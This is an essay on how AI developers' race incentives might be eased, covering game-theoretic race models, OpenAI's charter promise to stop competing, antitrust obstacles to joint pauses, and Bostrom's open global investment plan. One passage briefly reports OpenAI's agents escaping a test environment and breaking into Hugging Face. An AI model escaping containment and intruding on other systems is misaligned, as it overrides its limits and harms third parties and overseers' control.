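# Institutional Designs for Building Advanced AI with Less Racing, and How the Industry Could Move to Them

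## Why AI companies race, and what a different structure could change

A handful of private companies build the most advanced artificial intelligence, and they compete for customers, capital and staff. Frontier developers are organisations that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. In late 2026 the main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Chinese companies such as Alibaba are close enough behind to worry them. Several developers are openly working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful mental work, though definitions vary between documents. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

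Competition has brought better and cheaper AI, as it does with most products. It also gives every developer a race incentive, which is a reason to move faster or spend less on safety because a rival might otherwise build advanced AI first. Several otherwise different proposals would weaken that incentive by changing who builds, owns or controls advanced AI. In the most modest, a company promises in its charter to stop competing under certain conditions. Others would spread share ownership more widely, or put half of each company into a public fund. In the most ambitious, a government would nationalise AI development, taking ownership or control of private companies with or without payment, or several governments would set up a multilateral developer that they own or govern together.

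### Why each company says it cannot slow down alone

Google and Meta are listed companies that can pay for AI out of their advertising profits. Anthropic and OpenAI have no older business to fund them, so they depend on investors' money and on what customers pay for the models. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a foundation still exists alongside the business. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. That form gives directors room to accept a lower profit for the sake of safety, but it does not constrain competitors. In September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as preparing to list its shares after two profitable quarters in a row.

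On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that society may need to buy time, but that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research.

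Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they want the option of a pause later, backed by a third party, but don't want one now.

The statement's signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on the first day, with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 are from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. These are small shares of each workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi) quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, 3% of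 OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. It also remarks that xAI is conspicuously missing. The statement is therefore decent evidence of what senior researchers at four companies believe, but weak evidence of opinion among staff generally.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither defected. For an AI developer, defecting means racing. Racing keeps it from falling behind if its rivals race and puts it ahead if they slow down, so every developer races, including those that would rather nobody did. Axios also cites the money at stake, with roughly 40% of the American stock market now dependent on AI, and the fear of letting China take the lead.

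Anthropic had already made its own restraint conditional in this way. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the company supported a pause, but only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. In September, Amodei (2026) grouped possible measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier* by who would have to act. Anthropic could on its own let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and it committed to doing so. Limits on the rate of progress would require the other developers in democratic countries to take part, and a further step would be a deal with authoritarian governments.

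The companies also can't just agree to slow down. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products closely resembles what antitrust law is meant to prevent, and Felstead (2026) warned that the law might block the coordinated pause Anthropic had raised. Amodei likewise calls some forms of coordination legally challenging without government support. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a national pause, arguing that China would not join it. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," he said, according to Axios.

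AI companies' claim that they have no choice but to race is convenient for them, which is a reason for some doubt. Karpf accepts that commercial racing is dangerous, but he points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when Amodei proposed to pace it, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that OpenAI was working to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states while its leaders called for restraint. There is also some evidence that a company can slow down alone. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development without waiting for anyone else.

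Still, pausing briefly after an accident is much easier than giving up a year. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by late November, staff at both companies doubted their strongest internal models could be released safely. A developer in that position has to decide how much delay it can accept, which depends on how far ahead it is and how much it minds losing.

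### A model of the race

Those two quantities are central to the best-known formal treatment, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). In the model, several teams are trying to build the first transformative AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, the winner's safety level. Otherwise, there is a disaster that hits everybody.

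A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. Here e is enmity, which is what the team loses when a rival succeeds safely, as a fraction of what it loses in a disaster. Enmity is 0 if the team doesn't care who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. It can come from greed or fear as well as hatred. A company with e = 1 would regard losing the market as no better than the catastrophe its own staff warn about. Bessent's remark about China comes close to that view, but it is harder to believe that two firms in San Francisco see each other that way.

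Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between them the lead. Suppose the leader has chosen safety s.

- If the laggard lets the leader win, the AI is safe with probability s, and the laggard values that outcome at 1 − e. Its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s.
- If the laggard wants to win, it has to make up the lead by dropping its own safety below s − lead. Its payoff is then whatever safety level it has left.
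- Undercutting is therefore worth it until the laggard's safety falls to (1 − e) times the leader's. Below that point the laggard would rather lose.
- The leader is out of reach once s − lead is no higher than (1 − e) × s. Rearranged, that is s = lead / e at most.

The leader has no reason to be less careful than this, so it chooses s = lead / e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

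With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Any higher, and the laggard would have a reason to overtake it. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6. To win, the laggard would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would bring its expected payoff below 0.3. It expects 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) if it lets the leader win, so it has no reason to cut safety. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution. The laggard never builds the AI in any of these cases, but its presence still affects how careful the leader can be.

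To see what the number of teams does, let each team's capability be a random number between 0 and 1, every value equally likely. With n teams, their capabilities cut the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 stretches of equal average length, and the lead is one of those stretches, so the average lead is 1/(n + 1). At e = 1 the average safety is the same number. The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these values:

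| Number of teams | Average lead | Average safety at e = 1 | Average safety at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Halving enmity, or how much each team minds losing, almost doubles safety. It falls slightly short because a lead of 0.5 is then enough for full safety, and a larger lead adds nothing. Five teams at half enmity are about as safe as two teams at full enmity. On these assumptions, someone who cannot reduce the number of developers from five to two could do about as much good by making each of the five mind losing half as much.

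These figures are not forecasts. They assume that each unit of safety means giving up exactly one unit of capability, and nobody knows the real exchange rate. Armstrong and colleagues let the rate vary, and find that risk falls when capability matters more to winning and cutting corners matters less. They think this balance depends mostly on the technology, though people could steer research towards approaches where taking risks gains little.

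### Three things an institution can change

Institutional changes can affect the number of developers, their enmity and the size of the lead. When capabilities are known, the leader's safety depends directly only on the lead and the enmity, and extra teams do harm because they tend to shrink the lead. The effect of a merger therefore depends on who merges. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, with enmity e = 1. The lead is 0.1, and so is the leader's safety. If the top two merge without gaining capability, the lead over the remaining rival rises to 0.4, and so does safety. If the second and third merge instead, and pooling their work raises their capability to 1.0, the lead disappears and the leader takes no precautions. Both mergers reduce the number of developers, but on this model a joint project of runners-up is riskier than one that includes the leader. A sole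 developer would choose full safety because it would have no rival to outrun.

Enmity is the quantity that ownership could affect most directly. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. Common ownership, where the same investor holds shares in several competing companies, could also reduce it, because a rival's success pays that investor too. If a developer whose enmity was 1 could recover half of what it loses when a rival succeeds, its enmity would drop to 0.5, provided the people who decide how fast to go feel the compensation. Gains in an investor's portfolio would not compensate a chief scientist who wants to be first.

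A large lead lets the leader be more cautious, which is one argument for restricting China's access to advanced chips. But the model takes capabilities as given, whereas real rivals react to a leader by spending more. Writing about Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that being at the front gives a company more power to move others towards better safety practices but also speeds up the whole field.

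Armstrong and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that information about capability makes the race more dangerous. If no team knows its own or anyone else's capability, average safety at e = 1 is 1/2 with two teams and 1/5 with five, compared with 1/3 and 1/6 when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. A team that cannot tell whether it is behind has less reason to take risks. This is a problem for most coordination plans, because verifying that rivals have slowed down requires learning a good deal about them. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also get in the way of the trust that agreements require.

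The rule that more teams mean more risk also has an exception. Extra teams reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting for winning. Only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field.

### What the model leaves out

The teams in this model all know how dangerous each level of precaution is, whereas real developers don't know and disagree about it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, while others in the industry are far less worried. If developers misjudge the danger, the one that underestimates it most will tend to take the fewest precautions, which makes it more likely to win the race. The model therefore probably understates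 the risk.

It probably errs the other way by treating safety as only a disadvantage. Some safety work also improves the product, because customers will pay for an agent that follows instructions and doesn't break into other companies. Thezvi argues that developers do less of this work than their own self-interest would justify. Amodei describes a similar effect in hiring. Recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice told the companies they had turned down, and those companies then took more interest in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, but the mechanism is plausible. It applies only to precautions that rivals' customers and recruits can see, and holding back a finished model for six months is not obviously one of them.

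Later models have changed two further simplifications, the continuous choice of safety level and the single round of play. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) replace the continuous choice with a binary one. Each of two rival states either races towards superintelligence, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses for maximum safety. A state that pauses can still win if its lead is large enough. In this model, the harm from a catastrophe can also exceed the value of a safe win, and the states are unsure who would win. The outcome then depends on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be compared with losing.

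If both states think it bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If neither does, both race, which is the most likely result when they are nearly level. A region called Trust lies between these cases, where each state prefers to pause if the other does. A mutual pause is stable there once it has begun, so the states need reassurance about each other more than they need punishment. In another region, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard uses the opportunity to speed up.

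This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which promises are worthless without enforcement. But the model assumes that a pause removes the danger entirely, and the 15% comes from surveys of researchers who disagree widely. Roussel and colleagues say that the room for a moratorium currently seems limited. Their model also predicts a race when developers are nearly level, and the gap between American and Chinese models is shrinking. More hopefully, they claim that perceptions of the danger are rising. In the older model, this would lower enmity. If the gap a developer sees between its own success and disaster doubles, while the gap it sees between its own success and a rival's win stays the same, its e falls by half.

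*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) models developers who interact repeatedly, share knowledge if they cooperate, and face audits and sanctions if they don't. Cooperation can last if shared knowledge is valuable enough, verification is affordable and punishment is credible. The central condition is familiar from the theory of repeated games. Suppose a developer gets 10 in a period by cheating, 6 by cooperating and 2 while being punished. A cheater gains 4 now and loses 4 in every later period, so cooperation holds only if a developer gives the next period at least half the weight of the present one. Young's proof is only a sketch, and it relies on a theorem for games in which everyone sees every move, although the audits in the model catch a cheat just 80% of the time.

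The bigger doubt is whether the prospect of future dealings with each other will restrain developers. A developer that thinks automated research will soon put it permanently out of its rivals' reach has little to fear from later sanctions. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading companies believe such automation could be close.

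## A company's promise to stop competing: OpenAI's charter and the limits of self-binding

A company can try to ease the race somewhat by promising to stop competing. OpenAI made such a promise in April 2018, when it was a nonprofit research group with no products. In its charter, a one-page statement of principles, it wrote that it feared the late stages of AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project."

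OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements," but wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." Under that trigger, the rival would have to be closer to AGI than OpenAI, careful enough to deserve help, and more likely than not to reach AGI within two years. The charter doesn't name anyone to judge whether a rival meets these conditions, so in practice the decision falls to OpenAI's own executives and directors. Felstead (2026) remarks in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that OpenAI has not set any fixed criteria that it could later change.

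The 50% threshold is less firm than it looks, because nobody can forecast AGI precisely enough to tell a 25% annual chance from a 30% one. If a forecaster gives the rival a 25% chance of reaching AGI in each of the next two years, the overall chance is 44% (1 − 0.75²), and OpenAI keeps competing. At 30% a year, the overall chance is 51%, and OpenAI has to stop.

The term "safety-conscious" is just as loose. By September 2026 the obvious candidate was Anthropic, which Karpf thought was winning. In July the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had ranked Anthropic first of nine developers for safety, with a grade of C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. OpenAI could justify helping Anthropic by citing the ranking, but it could also cite the grade to justify refusing.

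The promise is still clever because, if rivals believed it, they would have a reason to be careful. The first careful project to get close would gain OpenAI's help. In the race model's terms, OpenAI would also be showing very low enmity towards that project. But if OpenAI withdrew, the leader's lead would grow only to its distance from the next competitor, and Google, Meta and xAI would still be racing.

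### What assisting could mean

A merger would end the competition between the two companies most completely, but it would need the approval of both boards and usually of shareholders, and competition authorities could challenge it. As a lighter alternative, OpenAI could license its research and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to the other company and remain separate, but it could then start competing again whenever it liked.

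Transferring people and computing power would be difficult. Employees would each have to accept the new job, and because California doesn't enforce most non-compete agreements, they could go to a third developer instead. Much of OpenAI's computing power comes from suppliers under long contracts, so a transfer would often need their consent, and OpenAI might still have to pay. Altman (2026) admits in *Our principles* that it looks weird to be "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small," and a company in that position relies on future sales to pay its bills.

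### Whether the promise still stands

OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the clause, and the charter on its website still included it on 24 June 2026. But the principles that Altman published that April leave it out, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In June, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that five core principles guide its work, and these are the five that Altman published in April.

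The closest replacement is a sentence in which Altman expects periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before OpenAI proceeds further. Unlike the charter, under which OpenAI stops and the other project finishes, the new principles have OpenAI continue once the problems are solved. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but the document contains no explanation of what happened to the old commitment.

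OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether any rival has met the clause's trigger, or how it would decide. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in 2023, cited the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as evidence that the company's structure gave it good incentives. OpenAI has since removed the cap. The clause is probably dormant, since there is little sign that OpenAI plans around it, though critics can still quote it.

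### Can a company's legal form hold the promise?

The charter is not a contract with anyone, so a rival or a member of the public would struggle to sue OpenAI for ignoring it. Corporate form might bind the company more effectively, because it determines who can replace the people in charge.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a capped-profit subsidiary, in which the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit's board kept control. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. It had the legal authority to do so but could not make the staff accept the decision. Within days nearly all of them had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, and the board brought Altman back. Reuters reported at the time that the directors had also approached Anthropic's Dario Amodei about merging the two companies, and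 that he declined. This is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to joining a safety-minded rival, though neither side presented it as an application of the charter.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation took about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, but it alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. At first nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, which makes the Foundation a weaker check than its formal powers suggest.

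The more useful constraint came from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states and could have contested the change. They obtained a commitment that on safety and security questions the company's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee of the Foundation can also halt a model's release. Without those terms, enforcement would depend mostly on shareholders, because the public cannot sue over how a public benefit corporation balances profit and purpose. Delaware law allows such suits only by shareholders who hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less.

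This structure protects a mission whose wording has become less detailed. In 2024, OpenAI cut its mission statement from several sentences to one, that AGI should benefit all of humanity (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*). The statement no longer includes the word "safely" (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). Directors who wanted to stop for safety reasons would have good legal protection, but the structure does not require them to help a competitor.

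Anthropic never made a stop-and-assist promise and took a different approach to the control problem. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of shares whose only real power is to elect and remove directors. Anthropic designed that power to grow in stages until it covered a majority of the board. The trustees can therefore choose who runs the company, but they don't run it themselves and cannot order a pause. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In 2023 Anthropic defended this provision as a failsafe for an untested arrangement, and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. The provision is a reasonable precaution against trustees who use their power badly, but it also lets investors override the trust when it is working well, if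 enough of them agree.

The incentive to keep competing grows with the company. Dubach reports in *Two Anthropics* that Anthropic's first large funding round raised $124 million in 2021, and that investors valued the company at $380 billion by February 2026. Dubach adds that Anthropic was founded on the argument that safety-minded developers have to stay at the frontier because powerful AI will arrive with or without them. A board that accepts this argument will see stepping aside as a failure of the mission, and independent trustees will not do much to change that if they accept it too.

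### How promises to pause fared

Developers have also made narrower promises to pause their own work if a model came close to some threshold of danger. These should be easier to keep because they don't require a developer to judge a rival or hand anything over. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated such commitments. Axios reported that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts."

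Seven outside reviewers graded the nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents, and five companies also answered a survey. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral received failing grades. The institute has long pressed for drastic action on AI risk, and several reviewers share its views. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights. These are fair reasons to discount the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing an old policy with a new one.

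OpenAI weakened its commitments in April 2025, when it revised them to say it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. A company that makes such an exception is being honest about competition, but it removes the restraint exactly when restraint would put it at a disadvantage. If each company's promise depends on what the others do, the companies will want to make a joint promise.

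### Why rivals can't simply agree to stop

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, are illegal per se, meaning a plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement exists. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing how much they harm competition against how much they benefit it.

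A company that decides by itself to stop competing has made no agreement, so section 1 does not apply. But Felstead notes that OpenAI also promised to assist the other project, which would presumably have to consent, and to work out terms with it. This part of the promise creates the legal risk, because it begins to look like two competitors agreeing that one of them will produce less, and courts regard restrictions on output as among the clearest violations.

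The companies also cannot count on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, holding that the rule of reason does not allow a defendant to claim that competition itself is harmful. An AI developer that defended a joint pause by arguing that racing is dangerous would be making much the same claim.

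Mergers fall under a separate law, section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits acquisitions likely to lessen competition substantially. The parties to a large deal must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and wait while the agencies decide whether to challenge it. A deal that isn't called a merger may still be reviewed. When Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection in 2024 and licensed its models, Britain's competition authority treated the arrangement as a merger before clearing it. If a merger went through, the combined company could slow down as much as it liked, because section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements between independent parties.

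On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, under section 1 of the Sherman Act over the calls for a slowdown. Their case relies almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that rivals would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks.

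The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. On behalf of paid subscribers, they want an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove). They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The case may well be weak, because public agreement that slowing down would be wise falls short of a deal to do it. But the plaintiffs filed it within days, and it shows what a company's lawyers have to worry about.

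### The proposed remedies

The mildest remedy is guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and Felstead suggests reviving the guidelines with explicit protection for AI safety research. The FTC's current chair, Andrew Ferguson, voted against the withdrawal. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

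For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow down deserved special protection. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed agency guidance. One pointed to the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The weakness of agency guidance is that it does not bind state governments or private plaintiffs, such as the four consumers in California.

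Congress could solve that problem with a statutory exemption. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026), proposed in July with one sponsor from each party, would create one. It would let companies share information and help each other deal with listed security risks, including AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down. It would also let them agree to delay developing, training or releasing AI if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that any other purposes played at most an insubstantial part.

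The bill could cover OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a rival, since stopping could qualify as an agreed delay. It would cover only some of the assistance OpenAI also promised. The definition of assistance is broad enough to include hardware, data and staff, but the recipient must use them for security purposes and have controls to limit other uses. OpenAI could lend researchers to a rival to test a dangerous model, but it probably couldn't hand over its data centres to help the rival finish AGI.

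The public could not see the companies' notices, so rivals might agree to hold back AI without their customers knowing. The attorney general could still seek to stop a pause by showing that it would probably increase the listed risks overall. Those risks include China developing AI in a way that seriously threatens national security, so an administration convinced that any delay helps China could use that argument against any pause.

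The political prospects for an antitrust exemption are not encouraging. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, and Latta offered similar language in the House in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. But the Trump administration dismissed the companies' bid for a broader exemption as "moat-digging," meaning it would protect them from new competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. American legislation also would not settle the legal question in other countries. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

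A third possibility is a joint venture or agreement that the government supervises. The Defense Production Act already allows something close to this. If the president finds that an agreement between competitors would help national defence, officials can convene them to make a voluntary one, and companies that follow it have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Such an agreement would protect a joint pause much better than guidance could, and an official's presence would make it harder for the companies to fix prices, but this approach requires a willing president.

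### Are the antitrust fears overstated?

Many people think the companies are exaggerating. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes ways to hold safety talks without one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes Ferguson as questioning the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time.

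The companies' own conduct partly supports the sceptics. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025, and they and four other large companies exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A later deal between OpenAI and Anthropic for more testing reached the contract stage and then collapsed. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) attributes the collapse to a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. A company can use antitrust law as an excuse for not doing something its commercial side never wanted.

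The best reply is that the companies have failed to cooperate even where cooperation would clearly have served their interests. Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and American companies would all gain by stopping it. Yet the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites this testimony in support of the Schiff–Banks bill. The article is advocacy, since its writers advised on the bill, but the companies have no obvious reason to fake reluctance here.

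The sceptics are probably right about testing each other's models, reporting incidents and setting technical standards, which courts would judge under the rule of reason and often approve. Their case is weaker for an agreement to stop. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that the possibility of antitrust action may deter companies even if their fears are unfounded, and treble damages strengthen that deterrent. One expert the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted preferred to avoid the problem by regulating AI development directly. If the law required every developer to stop at the same threshold, developers would not need to agree on it with each other.

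## Open Global Investment: keeping the companies and widening who owns them

Rivals might race less hard if they owned part of the winner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped to devise the race model in 2013, builds a plan on this idea in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Private companies would keep developing AGI, but people and governments all over the world could buy shares in them. He has in mind AGI capable enough to transform the economy, the labour market and national security. He offers the plan as an option to compare with others, is not very confident that it is the best, and intends it only for the years before superintelligence.

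### The five parts

- Wide international shareholding would let individuals, pension funds and governments buy in, including the governments of America's rivals. As an illustration, Bostrom caps each country's holding at 20% and creates three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. Anyone could buy the first class, but the other two might go only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.
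- Protection against expropriation would stop a government from seizing the company or its owners' gains. The host country would promise not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell, ideally in laws and treaties. The company could also keep data centres abroad, out of the host's reach.
- Stronger corporate governance would mean a board that meets more often and has its own means of checking on the company. Ideally, charities with a remit to benefit humanity would hold a good part of the shares.
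- A government framework would set safety standards, and the host could block a release or halt development altogether. Since AGI may advance faster than anyone can write rules, Bostrom expects the company and the government to work unusually closely, perhaps with officials stationed inside the company.
- Further international agreements, such as arms control or common safety rules, would come if and when states could agree on them. The company would not have to wait for them.

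One protection against expropriation is a remote kill-switch. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and American data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending a signal. With nine countries and a minimum of four signals, it would take six countries withholding their signals to shut the data centres down. An American president seems very unlikely to agree to this.

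Bostrom calls the present industry an "imperfect and partial approximation" of his model. When he wrote, in mid-2025, anyone could already buy shares in Google's parent company, Meta and most of the big chip companies. Large funds in friendly countries could probably negotiate a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. But most people could invest in those two only indirectly, and no government had promised to leave the owners alone if their gains became enormous. Bostrom wants to move the industry closer to his model, but much of his case is aimed at discouraging governments from nationalising it, which would move it further away.

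### What a 2% stake would change

A country that owns shares in the leading developer makes money if that developer succeeds. If the country overtakes or sabotages the developer, the shares lose most of their value. In the race model, owning the shares lowers the country's enmity, which matters most if the country is the runner-up.

The size of the effect depends on what the country stands to lose. If, for illustration, AGI makes the leader worth $20 trillion, a 2% stake is worth $400 billion. A small country worried mainly about its export industries might expect to lose $300 billion if the leader wins. The shares more than cover that loss, so the country's enmity falls to zero.

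A great power would also lose security and influence. If it values that loss at $10 trillion, and the gap between its own success and a disaster at $12.5 trillion, its enmity is 10 / 12.5, or 0.8. The shares reduce that only to 9.6 / 12.5, or about 0.77. A leader ahead by 0.3 could then raise its safety level from 0.375 to 0.39. Halving the great power's enmity would take shares worth $5 trillion, which is a quarter of the company and more than Bostrom's illustrative cap would allow.

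So shares do the most to reduce enmity in countries that were never going to race. They might make a real difference to a country in between, such as France or South Korea, which has to decide whether to spend public money on a national developer with a slim chance of winning. A stake in the leading company may be a better investment for it.

Even a large stake might not reduce enmity. A host government might refuse to sell the best AI abroad, as Bostrom acknowledges, and foreign owners would then profit from a technology they could not use. The owners also have to believe they will be paid. If the great power sees an even chance that the United States would freeze its shares in a crisis, the $400 billion is worth only $200 billion to it. China's leaders will remember that Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

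Owning shares also doesn't commit anyone to stop racing. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX, an investment company backed by the state of Abu Dhabi, has made about $20 billion on Anthropic while also backing rival developers. A government could similarly hedge by holding shares in an American developer while paying for its own project. Buying newly issued shares also gives the leading developer more money to go faster. One reader of Bostrom's paper suggested that countries could avoid this by buying only from existing shareholders.

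Bostrom says that shares are "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals abandon their own projects, though they might reduce the projects' urgency or scale. He thinks shares could be the deciding factor if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was likely to end in catastrophe. He also counts on rich and powerful individuals, who would have a personal reason to oppose sabotage or seizure if they owned shares. This should work better in America than in China, where the government has overruled its richest businesspeople before. In 2020, for example, it stopped Ant Group's stock-market listing.

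### Comparison with government projects

Bostrom compares his model with three public ones: the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort that built the atomic bomb with British and Canadian help; CERN, the physics laboratory that its member states run jointly; and Intelsat, a satellite consortium in which countries' votes roughly followed their investment and use.

| Model | Who has a stake | Who gains or loses from it | What it needs |
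|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Anyone who can buy shares, directly or through a fund | Companies keep their projects, and foreign elites can profit | Existing company law and private capital |
| Manhattan Project | One country, through its government | The host gains control, while companies and other countries lose out | Massive public funding |
| CERN | Member states | Great powers may find it fairer, but companies lose their lead | Public funding, an international agreement and a way to keep secrets among staff from many countries |
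| Intelsat | Member states, in proportion to investment | States earn a return, while companies get contract work | Public funding and an international agreement |

Bostrom measures inclusiveness with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If the United States nationalised AGI and every American had an equal stake, the world's coefficient would be about 0.96, because 95.8% of people would have nothing. He puts share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

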